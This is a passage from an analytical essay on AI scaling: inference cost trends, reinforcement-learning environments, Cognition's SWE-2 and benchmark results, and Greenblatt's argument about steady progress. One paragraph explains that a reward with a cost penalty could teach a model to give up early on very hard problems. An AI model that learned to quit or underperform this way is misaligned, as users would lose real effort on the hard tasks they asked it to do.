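In a reply published by Epoch AI, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), JS Denain agrees that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve, and that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs productively. But Denain doubts the figure of 10,000, because it comes from reading the slopes of a few points on charts without numbers.

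A small misreading changes the answer a lot. If the figures are exact, the rise from 33% to 66% averages 16.5 points per tenfold increase in training, so a 60-point gain would take about 3.6 tenfold increases, or roughly 4,300 times more training. If the true rise were 40 points instead of 33, the same gain would take 1,000 times more.

Better algorithms could also make the training curve steeper. Denain points out that ScaleRL's curve rose more than twice as steeply as the GRPO recipe's in the same experiments. Doubling the slope of OpenAI's training curve would halve the number of tenfold increases from four to two, cutting Ord's 10,000 to 100. ScaleRL's experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's, so the improvement in a leading model may differ. Denain thinks that training has probably become much more efficient since o1, largely because of better and more varied environments, but gives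 no measurement of their effect.

Denain's other argument is that long thinking doesn't stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, or about five a year. Denain estimates very roughly that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Benchmarks may somewhat overstate this fall, since small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

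This answers Ord's worry about the cost of using AI, but it doesn't show how much the next record will cost, because what became cheaper on FrontierMath was matching a score that a model had already reached.

Top performance didn't stall in the year after Ord's essay. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. For models without reasoning, the rate was 6 points a year. Ord could still be right about the poor returns to training, because the gains may have come from better pretraining, longer thinking or better algorithms.

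### The same models on an easier and a harder test

In September 2026 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released SWE-2, a model that shows how different the trends in top ability and cost can be. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that Cognition built it by training Kimi K3 further with reinforcement learning. On FrontierCode, Cognition's own programming test, SWE-2 came within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 64% lower cost, and within a few points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a quarter of the cost. The results on two versions of the command-line test Terminal-Bench look very different.

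| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |

On version 2.1, a cheap model scores higher than the most expensive ones, but all six models are so close to the maximum score that the test can hardly distinguish between them. On version 4, SWE-2 solves fewer than half as many tasks as GPT-6 Astra.

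Cognition's training did help with the harder tasks. It raised Kimi K3's score by 4.5 points on version 2.1 and by 5.8 points on version 4, which closed about a sixth of the gap to GPT-6 Astra. These results fit the view that reinforcement learning improves both a model's reliability and the range of tasks it can do, but that a better base model may matter more for the hardest tasks. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of Astra's lead comes from its base model.

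Part of SWE-2's low cost comes from its reward, which is

R = S − λC

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Cognition uses a different λ for each level of effort a user can choose. If λ were 0.1 per dollar, a success that cost $2 would earn 0.8, and one that cost $5 would earn 0.5.

A reward like this could teach the model to give up sooner on very hard problems, because when every attempt fails, the one with the smallest penalty gets the highest score. To avoid this, a company training on open problems would have to discard groups of attempts with no successes or remove the penalty from them.

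Scores on difficult work have risen quickly too. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, compared with about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Falling costs alone could not have produced this rise, because no model had scored much above 2.5% when the index was introduced.

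Freelance projects are still easier to define than research, because a client has specified the product and a person can compare the result with a professional's. Ordinary professional standards can also be hard for models to meet. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to its *Publications* page.

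### Whether better environments would speed up progress

In 2025 some people expected a sudden jump in ability once AI companies replaced their poor environments with good ones. Ryan Greenblatt argued against this in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research. He thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so extending the trend already accounts for further improvements of this kind. Steady progress comes from a series of advances, many of which look like breakthroughs to the people working on them, and the trend would slow without new ones.

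Greenblatt considers several replies.

- Companies may have started improving their environments only recently. Greenblatt answers that the effort would have to come from other work that was probably almost as useful.
- AI may soon be able to build good environments by itself. Greenblatt expects this to happen gradually, with models first helping people to build them.
- Companies may have been wasting much of their computing on badly run training. Greenblatt doubts that fixing this would be worth more than a fourfold increase in computing, or about half a year of progress.

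Greenblatt doesn't rule out a breakthrough, but counts only about two in the past 20 years that clearly broke the trend: training neural networks at large scale and perhaps scaling up pretraining on text. Reinforcement learning probably sped up progress in 2025, but by less.

The record since then mostly supports this argument. Spending on environments grew enormously, while the best score on Epoch AI's index rose roughly in a straight line. But a broad index might not show a jump in a single field, and mathematics may have had one in the autumn of 2026. Greenblatt was also writing mainly about software engineering, where companies already had many environments. Good environments for a field that has almost none might produce a larger jump there without changing the overall trend much.

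The argument is not a reason to stop building environments, because if the trend depends on a steady supply of better ones, a company that stopped buying them would fall behind. The trend also depends on other fast-growing inputs. The computing used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The index has risen 14 points a year, so each extra point has come with about 12% more training computing.

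### Why public results can't isolate the effect of environments

Measuring what environments contribute would require comparing models that differ only in the environments used to train them, but companies change many things between one model and the next. The causes are hard to separate even for Cognition's SWE-2, which is unusually well documented. SWE-2 scored 19.7 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4 than Cognition's previous model, SWE-1.7. Most of that improvement came with the new starting model, Kimi K3, which was already 13.9 points ahead of SWE-1.7 before Cognition trained it. But Moonshot had also given Kimi K3 a lot of reinforcement learning, so some of those 13.9 points may have come from Moonshot's environments.

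The other 5.8 points came from Cognition's own training. Cognition had tripled the number of its environments since SWE-1.7, but it also changed the training algorithm and made its graders stricter. Its announcement doesn't say how well SWE-2 would have done with the old environments.

The effect of model size is difficult to separate from other causes of improvement because better pretraining makes reinforcement learning more effective. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* finds that performance after reinforcement learning closely follows how well the base model predicted text. The performance ceiling also followed how well the base model predicted text in models with 20 million weights, the only size with enough data to estimate a ceiling. A company that bought better environments and also trained a larger base model would see a big improvement, and outsiders might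 credit all of it to the environments.

Inference causes a similar problem. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of long reasoning, so part of its benefit appears only when the model can use many tokens. If a new model scores higher but uses ten times as many tokens, the improvement could come from new skills, more thinking or both. Published scores often come without token counts or costs, which Gundlach and colleagues urge evaluators to report.

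A direct experiment would train two copies of one base model with the same algorithm and amount of computing, one on a third of the environments and the other on all of them. Both would then take the same difficult tests with the same budget. To compare ceilings as well as speed, both runs would have to continue until performance levelled off. Given the noise in Khatri and colleagues' estimates, detecting a difference of about two percentage points or less would probably require several repeats.

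Cheng and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind. They trained one copy of their model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. On the programming test CodeContests, pass@1024 rose in one copy and fell in the other. The choice of training tasks can therefore change what a model can solve, even when the algorithm and base model stay the same.

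But the effect of the same tasks can depend on the base model. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model from a different family, Google's Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, the equivalent measure on the 2025 AIME moved in the opposite direction from the first model's. An experiment on a small public model may therefore be a poor guide to how new environments would affect a leading one. The companies that own the leading models could run the comparison, but they have little reason to publish it, since competitors would learn from the result which environments are worth buying.
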